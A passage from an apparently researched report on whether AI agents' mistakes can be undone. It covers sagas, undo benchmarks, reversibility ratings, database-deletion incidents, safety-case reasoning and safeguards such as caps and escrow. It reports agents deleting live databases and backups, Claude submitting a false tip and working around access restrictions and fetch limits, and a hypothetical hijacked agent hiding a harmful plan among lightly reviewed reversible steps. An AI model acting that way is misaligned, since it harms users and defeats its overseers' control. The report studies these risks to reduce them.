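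People can gain much larger sums too. WSOC TV's *‘Amazing’: Customer says AI helped her get refund* (2026) describes the case of Suuz Martines, who had paid thousands of dollars in advance to a spa that then closed. She said that the bank behind the payment refused her claim for months. ChatGPT then suggested wording, documents to send and possible legal grounds, and she received an approval letter five days later. The television station had also contacted the bank about her case, so ChatGPT's advice may not have been the only reason for the approval.

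A business's refunds could therefore rise sharply without any increase in fraud. If a hotel chain overcharges a million guests by $6 each and only 2% of them complain, it refunds at most $120,000. If agents complained for half of the guests, it could have to refund $3 million. The chain might well suspect abuse, even though all the claims would be true.

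## Can software undo what an agent has done?

Software can restore an earlier state exactly if someone kept a full copy of it and nobody has seen or built on the change since. An agent's edits to private files often meet these conditions. Once an agent has booked a flight, sent an email or changed a record that other people use, the best remedy left is usually compensation. Exact restoration is harder when many agents share data, because other agents may use a wrong record before anyone notices the error.

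### Transactions and sagas

Databases have been able to undo unfinished changes reliably for decades. A transaction is a group of changes that a database makes together or not at all. To move $100 from a customer's savings to her current account, a bank's software subtracts $100 from one balance and adds it to the other. If the system crashes in between, the database rolls back the subtraction, so no money disappears. If both steps succeed, the database commits the transaction. It can then no longer roll back the changes, and other users can act on the new balances.

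If a long job keeps its transaction open until the end, other users have to wait for the records it is using. In *SAGAS*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed splitting such a job into a series of short transactions, called a saga. Each transaction commits separately, so other users can work in between. If a later transaction fails, the system runs a compensating transaction for each one already completed, normally in reverse order.

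Agents' errands suit this method because each company involved keeps its own database, and nobody can roll them all back together. Suppose a woman's agent arranges a trip to see a client in Boston. It books a $300 flight and a $450 hotel room, then emails the client to say when she will arrive. Two days later she notices that the agent chose the wrong week. Her agent works backwards through the three steps:

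| Step | Compensating action | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Email to the client | Send a correction | The client has read the first email and may have moved other meetings |
| Hotel room, $450 | Cancel before the deadline | The refund takes a few days to arrive |
| Flight, $300 | Cancel for a $75 fee | She has lost $75 |

Every compensating action worked, and the agent's log would show a complete recovery. The $75 is easy to see and repay, but no record that the woman or her agent can read shows that the client's week was rearranged.

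A saga also depends on knowing which steps took place. If the connection drops just after the agent requests the hotel room, the agent can't tell whether the hotel received the booking, and may try again and book a second room. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on this problem in 12 office tasks, such as renewing a subscription or wiring money. It ran each task once normally and once with a lost confirmation. The agents completed 84% of the normal runs. When they had completed a task normally, they recovered from the lost confirmation only 47% of the time. Agents that simply tried again duplicated the action in 53% of trials.

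The main study used two small models, but tests with commercial models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, also found a gap between how well models did a task and how well they recovered from a fault. A simple remedy worked well where servers supported it. The agent attaches a label, called an idempotency key, to each request, and the server ignores a second request with the same label. On wire transfers, this raised recovery from 65% to 100%. But the servers recognised the keys in only three of the 12 tasks, so the agent's developer could not have fixed the problem alone.

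### Five classes of action

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring something exactly:

- Someone recorded the earlier state in full.
- The person or organisation the agent works for can put that state back without anyone else's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

A log of changes may meet only the first condition. The email fails the third condition as soon as the client opens it, even if the woman keeps a perfect copy of her outbox.

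Waghmare and Sufi use these conditions to sort agents' actions into five classes, from R0 to R4. They then rated 536 tools that agents can use through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software:

| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Looking up a flight | 333 |
| R1, restorable | Putting back the recorded earlier state | Editing a private file after saving a copy | 31 |
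| R2, compensable | A known further action at a limited cost | Booking a flight with a fixed cancellation fee | 18 |
| R3, hard to recover | A person's help, an outside process or unlimited effort | Changing who has access to an account | 39 |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing would be enough | Emailing a client | 115 |

Of the 203 tools that change anything, 115 (57%) are in the hardest-to-reverse class. The share of agents' changes that are irreversible may differ, because agents may use some tools far more often than others. The registry also rates each tool by its broadest effect, and separate rules put some narrower uses in an easier class.

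The ratings are drafts that Waghmare and Sufi prepared with AI assistance. Sufi reviewed 150 of the tools, mostly by approving batches of ratings that an AI had proposed. Only 75 of his 148 ratings matched the registry. He chose a harder class for 67 tools and an easier one for six.

Sufi agreed with the registry on most of the tools he reviewed at the two ends of the scale, 28 of 34 in R0 and 30 of 34 in R4. But he agreed on only one of the 31 tools in R1, the class for exact restoration. This matters because the suggested policy lets agents carry out R1 actions without asking first. Some of the disagreement comes from the definitions, which leave unclear whether a change that also notifies a colleague counts as disclosure.

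The sample included every R1 and R2 tool but only a tenth of the R0 tools. Weighting each class by its size in the registry would raise the overall match slightly, to about 74%. Neither figure measures accuracy, because Sufi helped write the paper and had seen the AI's suggestions.

### When a colleague has edited the file since

Restoring an old copy can destroy good work along with the mistake. Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways of undoing an agent's edit to a text file. One puts back the copy saved before the edit. Another does so only if nobody has changed the file since. The third is a merge, which compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current version, and tries to remove only what the agent changed. All four test files gave the same results:

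| Since the agent's edit | Put back the old copy | Put it back only if unchanged | Merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has touched the file | Restores the file | Restores the file | Restores the file |
| A colleague has edited another paragraph | Erases the colleague's work | Leaves the decision to a person | Removes the agent's edit and keeps the colleague's |
| A colleague has edited the same line | Erases the colleague's work | Leaves the decision to a person | Leaves the decision to a person |

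They found similar problems in a small database. An agent created a table, and someone else then added a row to it. Deleting the table restored the database's earlier state exactly but also erased the new row. A test that only compared the database before and after would have counted this as a perfect recovery.

In Git, which programmers use to store successive versions of their code, the usual undo command steps back by one version. When a colleague had saved a version after the agent's, the command removed the colleague's version from the project's history and left the agent's mistake in place. The colleague's file was still on the disk, but someone would have had to know to look for it.

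Whether an action is reversible can also depend on details an agent is unlikely to check. When Waghmare and Sufi closed a browser tab with unsaved text in a plain text box and reopened it, the text came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Text in an editor that supports formatting was lost in all three browsers.

These tests show that an undo can fail even when every command works as documented. They don't show how often an undo fails in real use, because they were small, controlled tests on invented files, chosen to probe particular weaknesses.

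Merging has another limit, which the tests didn't cover. Suppose an agent changes a price in a proposal from $40 to $400, and a colleague then adds a paragraph at the end with a total based on $400. The merge restores the $40 but keeps the colleague's paragraph, so the total is wrong. Because the edits are in different places, the software doesn't detect that one depends on the other.

One response to conflicting changes is to show them to the user. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) describes TaskVM, a prototype that labels each action as reversible, compensatable or irreversible. If a colleague changes a document while the agent is working on it, TaskVM marks the conflict and asks the user to settle it. In a study with 37 people, users felt more in control of recovery than with an ordinary chat interface. The agents' results were the same in both conditions, so the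 study measured how people felt about the system, not whether they recovered more work. Someone also has to settle each conflict, which uses up correction capacity just as it does when staff read a refund claim.

### Four designs for undoing agents' work

Four research systems adapt these older ideas for agents. Two prepare to undo steps that fail, one determines how much to undo when the user's wishes change, and one looks for a way to undo an action before letting the agent take it.

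*SagaLLM* (2025), by Chang and Geng, applies sagas to plans that several agents carry out together. It works out a compensating action for each step while building the plan, and runs those actions in reverse order if the plan fails. It also records how the steps depend on each other. In the Boston trip, that record would list the email as dependent on the flight booking, so an agent that cancelled the flight could find the email and correct it too. The system stores the reasons for each decision as well, because language models tend to lose track of earlier details in a long task.

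STRATUS repairs faults in cloud software in limited batches. Its "undo agent" records all actions so that it can reverse them, starting with the latest. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports that STRATUS decides whether to keep each batch by measuring how severe the fault is. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) reports that STRATUS succeeded at least 1.5 times as often as earlier agents on two sets of simulated faults. STRATUS works in favourable conditions, because a company that controls its own servers can restore a setting without an outsider's consent. The severity check might have helped at Knight Capital, where engineers increased the losses by rolling back seven working servers.

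Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, consider a user who changes her instructions while the agent is still working. They divide actions into those with no effect on the world, and those that are reversible, compensable or irreversible. When a new instruction arrives, their system finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with it. The system returns to the point just before that action, undoes what followed as far as it can, and continues from there. The cost of the change is:

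cost = compensating actions + completed work thrown away

Zhai and colleagues prove that returning to this point has the lowest cost, provided that both costs rise the further back the system goes. They also prove that no algorithm can avoid the cost of a conflicting compensable action, or fully satisfy the new instruction after a conflicting irreversible one. This second result follows almost directly from how they define the classes. In practice, it means that a more capable model can avoid mistakes but can't reverse an action such as sending an email.

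In 1,008 runs with the model DeepSeek-V3, on simulated tasks such as planning an event, the system produced results about as good as starting again while wasting about a fifteenth as many steps. But it can undo more than necessary. If the woman going to Boston asked for a later flight on the same day, the system would cancel both the flight and the hotel the agent booked after it, even though the hotel was still right.

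POLAR, the system that Kang and colleagues built, acts earlier. Before an agent changes anything, POLAR looks for a sequence of actions that would reverse the change and scores each of them from 0 to 1. An exact reversal scores close to 1, a cancellation with a fee scores less, and a message to an outsider scores 0. The sequence gets the score of its weakest step:

score of the sequence = lowest score of any step in it

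POLAR blocks the action if the score is below 0.8 or if it finds no way to undo the action. If the flight's cancellation fee lowered the booking's score to 0.75, the agent could not book the flight, even though the woman had asked for it.

Such refusals may explain POLAR's mixed results. Kang and colleagues tested it with six models in simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. The average task-completion score rose in eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. On the airline tasks, the four weaker models improved by 0.11 to 0.18 points out of 1, while the two stronger ones did worse. In the shop, one of the stronger models' scores fell from 0.455 to 0.213. A simplified version of SagaLLM's method improved the score in seven combinations. These scores measure only whether the agent finished the task as the simulated customer wanted, not how much harm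 the systems prevented.

Most research on agents with long-term memory includes no way to undo what an agent has done. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works, mostly about agents that keep information from one task to the next. Of these, 269 deal with retrieving stored information and 127 with updating it, but only 27 include any form of rollback. Rollback in those 27 can mean reverting a stored fact, undoing a half-finished task or reversing an effect on the outside world, which Ding and colleagues say is the rarest. The survey covers research papers, so commercial products may do better or worse.

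### The deletion of a course database

Coding agents have deleted real databases, and recovering the data depended mostly on having a copy that the deletion couldn't reach. One of the best documented cases began on 26 February 2026, when Alexey Grigorev was using Anthropic's Claude Code to update a website. He also ran an online course platform, which held two and a half years of students' homework, projects and leaderboard entries.

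A setup mistake on Grigorev's new laptop left the software unable to distinguish the live platform from duplicates it was supposed to clean up, according to Fortune (2026). The agent proposed destroying the duplicates, and Grigorev approved. The command removed the whole live system, including the database. It also deleted the automatic backups, as he explains in his blog post *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*.

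Grigorev asked Amazon Web Services, which hosted the platform, for help and upgraded to a more expensive support plan to get it faster. Amazon's staff found a backup that customers couldn't see and restored the database from it about 24 hours after the deletion. The main table of students' answers held 1,943,200 rows, according to BestHub, a site for developers. Grigorev recovered all his data, but his students had lost a day's access and he was paying about 10% more for hosting.

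Grigorev's approval gave little protection because he had made the same mistake as the agent about what the command would delete. The three people who approved Citibank's payment to the Revlon lenders also misunderstood what they were approving. Grigorev later wrote that he had relied on the agent too much.

Two months later, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database of PocketOS, whose software runs car rental businesses. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that a single command also deleted the backups. The hosting company, Railway, stored them in the same volume as the data, and the newest other copy was three months old, the founder wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Railway at first seemed unable to help but later restored the data, apparently in full, according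 to Tom's Hardware. It then extended a 48-hour delay on deletions to commands like the one the agent had sent, so customers now have time to undo them.

In July 2026, Antipov (2026) reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a live database for a test one and destroyed it. Backups restored only part of the data.

Grigorev and PocketOS each recovered because a hosting company's staff worked on their case individually. If a faulty update led an agent to delete 5,000 customers' databases in an afternoon, the staff could not do that for every customer. A hosting company that held copies of all the databases could restore them together, as Bithumb did with its customers' balances. But neither Grigorev nor PocketOS knew beforehand that a usable copy existed, so they could not have counted on one.

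### When agents build on one another's changes

An error that spreads through shared records is harder to undo than a deletion, because it may go unnoticed for hours while people keep working. Suppose an agent at a manufacturer records the cost of a part as $4 instead of $40 at 9 am. Other agents use that figure to write quotes, place orders and plan production. Suppose also, using invented numbers, that each wrong record leads to three new ones an hour later, and that 5% of these changes are irreversible.

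If each wrong record leads to k others every hour, the total after t hours is:

wrong records = (k^(t+1) − 1) / (k − 1)

With k at 3, the total roughly triples every hour. The chance that someone can still reverse all of them is 0.95 multiplied by itself once for each record:

| When someone notices | Wrong records | Chance that all are reversible |
|---|---|---|
| 9 am | 1 | 95% |
| 10 am | 4 | 81% |
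| 11 am | 13 | 51% |
| Noon | 40 | 13% |
| 1 pm | 121 | 0.2% |

Correcting the original cost at 1 pm takes a moment but leaves 120 other records wrong. On average, about six of the changes would be irreversible. Real errors would spread less predictably, since many uses of a figure produce no further records and someone might notice a quote for a tenth of the normal price. But the table shows why the time before anyone notices an error matters more for agents than for a clerk with a paper ledger, whose colleagues might use the figure twice in a morning.

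Restoring last night's backup would remove all 121 mistakes, along with everything else the company did that morning. The company could instead trace which records came from the wrong figure and reverse only those. SagaLLM keeps the trail needed for this within one plan, but agents from different companies, or agents bought separately by different departments, are unlikely to share such a trail. Some of the records will also be promises the company has made to other people. A customer who accepted a quote may have used it to quote a price to her own customers, much as some traders in 2010 had resold shares before the exchanges cancelled their purchases.

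Agents' memories raise the same difficulty. An agent may store a summary of what it has read and later rely on that instead of the original. Ding and colleagues found that systems which correct a stored fact rarely re-examine the summaries and habits the agent derived from it. The agent's memory could therefore contain both the corrected cost and a note that the part is cheap, and the agent could go on recommending the part. Deletion has the same weakness, because a summary can still contain a fact after the agent has erased the original.

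Even a perfect trail would not help once information has reached an outsider. If an agent sends a salary spreadsheet to the wrong client, the company can delete its own copy and ask the client to do the same, but the client still knows the salaries. Some leaks have a partial remedy. A company can change a leaked password, making the old one useless, but a patient whose diagnosis leaks has no similar remedy.

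Disclosures can also be hard to recognise. Fetching a web page looks like reading, but the request goes to whoever runs the site, and an attacker can trick an agent into including private data in the address. Waghmare and Sufi examined 29 recorded runs in which an attack had succeeded and they could identify the action responsible. A rule that paused the agent only before it changed something would have caught 18 of those actions. A stricter rule, which also treated web requests as possible disclosures once the agent had read any data, would have caught all 29. In 1,209 ordinary runs without an attack, the stricter rule would have required approval 1,904 times, only nine more than the first rule. All the recordings came from one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and nobody has tested how people would respond to the approval requests.

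## What becomes of a safety case that assumes errors can be reversed?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A case that relies on reversing an agent's errors can hold while errors are few and someone notices them quickly. It can fail when many errors happen at once, because people may then reverse a smaller share of them. It is unclear whether any published safety case rests mainly on this argument, but companies and governments already use parts of it to decide what agents may do without asking permission.

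### Where people rely on reversibility

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) studied how customers use the company's models as agents. It included a random sample of 998,481 tool calls, each a single action such as running a command or sending a message. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Anthropic called its main figures "reassuring" because "most agent actions are low-risk and reversible" and people are usually involved, but it warned that averages can hide riskier uses.

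Singapore's government recommends using reversibility to set AI agents' permissions. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority, lists reversibility among the factors that determine how much harm an agent's error can do. It advises organisations to require human approval for irreversible actions, and its examples are permanently deleting data, sending communications and making payments.

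The framework also describes how Dayos, a business software company, applied this idea to its own IT support. Dayos scored each type of request on how much harm an error would do, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step:

| Share of requests | Examples | Reversibility | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Full | Act once the user confirms, with no engineer involved |
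| 30% | Corrections to links between systems | Partial | Propose a fix for an engineer to approve |
| 10% | Security changes, new software releases | Limited | Nothing |

A reviewer checks a sample of the first group biweekly. Dayos considers this enough because "errors can be corrected without any lasting damage".

Other developers combine reversibility with different tests. Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, can read files without approval but needs it to edit them or run commands. Approval to edit lasts for one session, while approval for a command can be permanent unless a later version of the command looks suspicious. In the coding tool Cursor, lists of permitted commands and sandboxing (running code where it can't affect other systems) cover many actions, so only a small share reach the software that reviews them. *Parallax* (2026), a proposed design for secure agents, uses reversal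 as a last defence against harmful actions that get past its earlier checks. It acknowledges that reversal may not work for sent emails or other companies' systems, and requires human approval there.

None of these documents is a safety case. Anthropic's study describes how people use agents, Singapore's framework is guidance, and the rest are product rules or designs. But together they suggest an argument that a safety case could make:

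1. The agent's actions can be reversed.
2. Someone notices each error within the undo window.
3. The correction system reverses a known share of errors.
4. That share does not fall as errors multiply.

If all four premises hold, the remaining harm is small and grows only in proportion to the number of errors.

### Whether the action can be reversed

Anthropic's 0.8% is the irreversible share of all actions, including those that change nothing. If an agent looks up 124 records and then emails a customer, only 0.8% of its actions are irreversible, but the email is the only one that affected anyone. Waghmare and Sufi rated 57% of the tools that change anything as irreversible. The two figures don't conflict, because Anthropic counted actions, while Waghmare and Sufi counted tools regardless of how often agents use them.

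The figure is also weak evidence about shopping agents, because e-commerce made up no more than a few per cent of the calls in Anthropic's sample. Software engineering made up nearly half, and jobs with many repeated file edits, which are often easy to undo, counted more heavily. Claude labelled the calls, and Anthropic checked the labels against internal data where it could, but privacy rules kept staff from inspecting customers' data by hand.

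Even if few actions are irreversible, many jobs can include one. If each call had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, about a third of 50-call jobs would include at least one irreversible action. This is only an illustration, because real calls aren't independent. A safety case would need the share of errors that are irreversible rather than the share of actions, and Anthropic did not measure that.

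Labels can also describe the command instead of its consequences. IMDA gives scheduling a meeting as an example of an easily reversed action, because the agent can reschedule it. But rescheduling undoes less if the other person has already rearranged her week, as with the Boston trip. For this reason, *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends describing an undo by its consequences.

### Whether anyone notices in time

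On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page belonged to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, which collects tips for the Philadelphia police. The agent filled in a form indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

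The police knew nothing about the tip until Anthropic told them, 81 days after the agent sent it. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) gives the date as 7 October. The police then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached them.

The tip did little harm because it was marked as spam, not because anyone corrected it. If a detective had read it and questioned a suspect or called the victim's family, Anthropic could have withdrawn the tip but could not have undone the conversation.

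Many deadlines for undoing mistakes would have passed within those 81 days. A US company has five banking days to reverse a faulty payroll file. If the agent had made a card payment on 18 July and the charge had appeared on a 31 July statement, the customer's 60 days to report it would have ended on 29 September, eight days before Anthropic contacted the police.

This was one incident in a company's own testing, so it can't show how long agents' errors usually go unnoticed. But Anthropic ran the agent and knows its own models well, which should have made the error easier to find than most. Anthropic has also been slow to find more serious incidents. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had gained access to outsiders' systems during security tests, in incidents dating back to April. Another incident, from January, came to light only in August. The first search, of about 141,000 transcripts,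 had missed a set in which the model also had internet access, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

Ordinary users may notice some errors sooner, because they see the results. Yet they tend to stop approving each action as they gain experience. In a February study, Anthropic found that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while those who had used it 750 times did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, which Anthropic reasonably takes as a sign that they are watching. But someone who interrupts an agent after it has acted still has to undo what it did, so supervising by interruption depends more on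 reversibility than approving each step does.

### Whether the share of errors reversed is known

Correction systems usually record what happens to claims, so they miss errors that nobody reports. Cardholders win about nine in ten disputes, but that figure excludes people who never noticed a wrong charge or didn't think it worth disputing. Even the records of claims can be unreliable, because definitions of relief can differ, as they did in US credit-reporting complaints.

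Software can also make a failed recovery look successful. In *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents*, Zhang and Liu (2026) tested what happens when an interrupted agent resumes from saved work. Sometimes the system restored the files exactly and the agent finished its task, even though the rules did not allow it to resume from that point. Suppose an agent is preparing a contract when its computer crashes, and it resumes from a saved draft that the company's lawyer has since withdrawn. The company would send out the wrong contract, but a log that counts restored files and finished tasks would record the recovery as a success.

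### Whether the share holds as errors multiply

The invented shopping assistant from earlier sections makes 5,000 errors on a normal day, and the office that handles its claims can decide 6,000 a day. Suppose each error costs a customer $60, every customer complains, and the office reverses 95% of the errors it decides. Suppose also that a loss counts as unrecovered if the office hasn't decided the claim within 90 days. Then:

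unrecovered loss = $60 × (errors − 0.95 × claims decided in time)

On a normal day the office decides all 5,000 claims and $15,000 goes unrecovered. After the faulty update there are 200,000 claims. The office decides 6,000 of them that day. If it then deals with each day's 5,000 new claims first, it has time for only 1,000 old ones a day, or 90,000 over the next 90 days. It therefore decides 96,000 in time and leaves about $6.5 million unrecovered:

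| | Errors | Decided within 90 days | Share of losses recovered | Unrecovered loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal day | 5,000 | 5,000 | 95% | $15,000 |
| Bad day, new claims first | 200,000 | 96,000 | 46% | $6,528,000 |
| Bad day, oldest claims first | 200,000 | 200,000 | 95% | $600,000 |

If new claims are handled first, a 40-fold rise in errors raises unrecovered losses about 435-fold. Each extra error adds an average of $3 to the unrecovered loss until there are 96,000 errors, and the full $60 after that. One such day a year would leave more unrecovered than the other 364 days combined, which would leave about $5.5 million. A company that tested its assistant only on normal days would see a steady 95% recovery rate and no sign of this risk.

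The last row of the table shows how much the order of the queue matters. If the office takes the oldest claims first, the unrecovered loss rises only in proportion to the errors, provided the limit is longer than the 33 days this takes. If it takes the newest first, the $6.5 million loss may still be temporary, because the office keeps deciding old claims after day 90. The loss becomes permanent if late claims expire or the firms that owe the money have failed.

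The calculation optimistically assumes that every customer complains. If a fifth of them never noticed the error, even a normal day would leave $72,000 unrecovered, almost five times as much.

Real correction systems have departed from the fourth premise in both directions. Under the 2010 rules, stock exchanges deliberately cancelled a smaller share of bad trades when an error affected many stocks. Bithumb took back 99.7% of its mistaken bitcoins on the same day. The premise is more plausible when one operator can reverse every error from its own records, as Bithumb could, than when people have to judge each claim.

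### Reversible actions get the least review

*When Agents Act Unwatched* argues that the harder an action is to repair, the more review it should get beforehand. This is sensible when reviewers are scarce, but it means reversible actions get the least review. The software that Waghmare and Sufi built follows this approach by default, requiring approval only before actions in the three classes that are hardest to undo and leaving the two easiest to existing permissions.

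A wrong label can then cause the software to skip a check. Developers of agents' tools often supply their own labels, which indicate whether a tool only reads data or might destroy it. Waghmare and Sufi compared these labels with their own draft ratings for 481 tools. Software that relied on the developers' labels would have skipped approval for 20 tools that Waghmare and Sufi rated as needing it, and asked for approval for 41 that they rated as not needing it. It isn't clear whether the labels or the ratings were right.

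A correct label can also remove a check. Waghmare and Sufi used recordings of agents at work to simulate software that saved a copy of certain private files before an agent added text to them. The copies would have made 15 of these additions reversible, so the software would no longer have asked for approval. Fourteen of the 15 came from test runs in which the designers had planted hostile instructions for the agent. They don't say how many of the 14 were malicious. All 15 files could be restored exactly in the simulation, but someone would first have had to realise that a file needed restoring, and the approval request was one chance to do so.

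The first and second premises can therefore work against each other. At Dayos, the label "fully reversible" justifies leaving out engineers, who are the people most likely to spot a technical error. Users will report a password that doesn't work, but an employee who receives more access than she should has less reason to report it. The biweekly audit might miss this too. If the agent closes 1,000 requests between audits and gets five wrong, a reviewer who reads 100 at random has a 59% chance of seeing none of the five.

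If a faulty update made 200 of the 1,000 wrong, she would see about 20. A burst of errors is easier to notice than a few scattered ones, but harder to correct.

### When reversible actions add up

Many reversible actions can together have an irreversible result. IMDA warns that one invented stock figure could lead an agent to reorder far too much in later steps. Suppose this happens to a garden centre with $60,000 in the bank. Its purchasing agent places 25 orders of $2,000 with 25 suppliers, all of which give full refunds within 30 days. The owner notices on Wednesday and cancels everything, but the refunds will take two weeks. On Friday she owes her staff $30,000 and has $10,000 left. If nobody will lend her the difference, she may have to close before the refunds arrive.

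Every supplier pays in full, so the correction system would record 25 successes. It would not record the total outstanding at one time, which cannot be seen from any single order. A rule that checked each order for reversibility would have passed all 25. Anthropic's 0.8% has the same limitation, because the study could only analyse calls in isolation, not how they combined into longer sequences.

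Nobody appears to have documented an agent causing a bankruptcy in this way. The closest real case in this respect is Knight Capital, whose small average losses added up over 4 million trades. The comparison is loose because the exchanges let most of Knight's trades stand.

### Why most of these failures are tolerable

A company could repair the argument by making the office's capacity a condition. In the example, the safety case could state that the assistant is safe as long as no day brings more than 96,000 errors and the office keeps capacity for 1,000 claims a day in reserve. This is much better than assuming the 95% will always hold, because someone can check the condition and stop the assistant when it isn't met.

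However, the condition can fail without a faulty update. If the assistant grew to 1.2 million purchases a day at the same error rate, it would produce 6,000 claims on a normal day and use up the whole reserve. Claims from a second fault during the 90 days would need the same staff. The assistant's provider usually doesn't run the offices that decide card disputes, so it would depend on banks to report their spare capacity.

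The harm from most failed refunds is also only financial. In the example, about 109,000 people lose $60 each, or $6.5 million in total. If this happened one day a year and the provider covered every loss, it would cost the provider less than two cents per purchase. A safety case for a shopping agent can reasonably accept some such losses. The same reasoning would be much harder to accept for an agent that books medical appointments because, as IMDA points out, a wrong appointment may affect a patient's health.

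To argue that an AI model won't cause a catastrophe, developers generally claim that it isn't capable of one, that safeguards would stop it or that it wouldn't try, rather than that the harm could be reversed. In February 2026 Anthropic published a report that judged the risk of sabotage by its models to be low but not negligible, according to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026). In the report, Anthropic also disclosed that in some tests two models had knowingly given small amounts of help towards developing chemical weapons. Nobody could defend such help by saying that its effects can be reversed.

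### What would connect failed refunds to catastrophe

Failed refunds could contribute to a catastrophe only if the failure spread beyond consumer payments. The most direct possibility is a financial crisis, but that looks unlikely. A large bank could absorb losses of $6.5 million, and Bithumb survived an error of about $40 billion because it could reverse most of the error. A crisis would require far larger, irreversible losses at many connected firms within the same few days.

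Habit is a more plausible connection. A company whose agents have made only minor, reversible mistakes may come to trust them with work where mistakes are serious and hard to reverse. Dayos says it will reconsider whether agents could take on some of its riskiest requests once safeguards have improved and worked well in real use. That is a careful policy, but a good record on password resets is weak evidence about security changes. The resets look safe partly because people could fix them, so even an agent that often made mistakes could have caused little lasting damage.

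The case most directly relevant to AI safety is an agent that pursues a goal its developers never intended or is under an attacker's control. It could copy files, open an account and request access to another system. Each step would get little review because it could be reversed, but together the steps could add up to something nobody could undo. A known rate of accidental errors would not predict how often this happens, because the agent would be choosing the actions that people check least.

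There is little evidence for this last possibility. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026), the October report that covered the Philadelphia tip, describes Claude working around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Claude also used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web-fetching tool. Anthropic attributed most of the behaviour in the report to persistence, meaning that Claude worked around an obstacle when it should have stopped, and said the cases had minimal real-world impact. An agent that gets around a restriction to finish its task is very different from one that hides a harmful plan among reversible steps.

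## What could keep correction working, and at what cost?

Most of the useful measures act before an agent's mistake becomes final, because software can block a bad purchase, while reversing one often requires people. These measures also delay or block some good purchases. After a burst of errors, the most promising remedy is to make a single decision for everyone affected and cover the cost with money already set aside. Insurance is least dependable when one fault causes many losses at once.

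### Limits on what agents can do

A spending cap limits how much one agent can lose. In the payment system that Mohammadkhani and colleagues propose, an agent pays from a digital wallet that rejects any payment that is above a set size or would take the agent's recent spending over a limit. Someone who hijacks the agent can't exceed either limit.

Caps help much less when many agents make errors at the same time. If a million people each cap their agent's spending at $200 a week, a shared fault could cost them $200 million in a week without any agent exceeding its cap. Low caps also send more purchases back to users for approval, which removes much of the point of having an agent.

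Rate limits restrict how often an agent can do something. A limit of two identical items a day would stop an agent from ordering the same kettle 40 times. It would also delay a hotel manager's order for 40 kettles until she confirmed it.

Staged releases limit the damage from a faulty update, but they also delay good updates. Suppose the invented shopping assistant, which makes a million purchases a day, has an error rate of 0.5%. Its provider gives each update to 1% of customers for five days, so that parcels have time to arrive, then to 10% for another five days, and then to everyone. If a good update cuts the error rate to 0.4%, the delay allows about 9,450 errors that an immediate full release would have prevented. If a bad update raises the rate to 5.5% and nobody notices for five days, it causes 2,500 extra errors, compared with 250,000 if everyone had received it at once. On these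 figures, the delay is worthwhile if at least one update in 27 is that bad. Delaying an update that fixes a security flaw is harder to justify, because attackers could use the flaw in the meantime.

An automatic pause would stop agents when many of them start doing the same unusual thing, much as exchanges' price bands can halt trading in a share. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) includes "circuit-breakers" for agents among the safeguards insurers have reason to develop. But someone has to notice the pattern, and when the orders are spread over thousands of shops, probably only the agents' provider or a large payment company would see it.

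A pause can also stop agents that are working properly. When concert tickets go on sale, thousands of agents may rush to the same page, and a half-hour pause would make their users miss out on the tickets.

A pause can also come too late. Mohammadkhani and colleagues' design lets two of three key-holders together halt payments for one seller or for the whole system, but the halt takes effect only after 24 hours. The delay presumably guards against rash or dishonest use of this power. In the invented example, a faulty update causes 200,000 errors in a day, so all of them could occur before a halt took effect. The design's one immediate pause, for a stablecoin that loses its value, blocks only new deposits.

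### Checks and escrow before payment

Shops can check an order again just before they take payment. *A Decision-Centered Reference Architecture for Trustworthy Agentic Commerce* (Sfiris, 2026) describes software that checks whether the price, the stock, the shop's policies or the agent's spending authority have changed since the shop approved the order. In each of seven invented scenarios, something relevant had changed, and the software blocked the action until the shop made a new decision. These tests show that the mechanism works as designed, but they don't measure how often a real shop would need it. The check would catch a hotel rate that rose while an agent was comparing rooms, but not the ski jacket bought for Lisbon, because nothing about the jacket had changed.

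Escrow holds the buyer's money until the seller has met agreed conditions. Mohammadkhani and colleagues' Agentic Settlement Protocol does this with stablecoins, which sit in a program on a blockchain that releases them under fixed rules. If an agent books a hotel room for $512.40, the steps are:

1. The agent asks for a price. The hotel's booking system holds a room and reports when the hold will end. The agent receives a signed offer that fixes the price and the deadlines.
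2. The agent signs, and $512.40 moves from its wallet into escrow. The hotel has received nothing yet.
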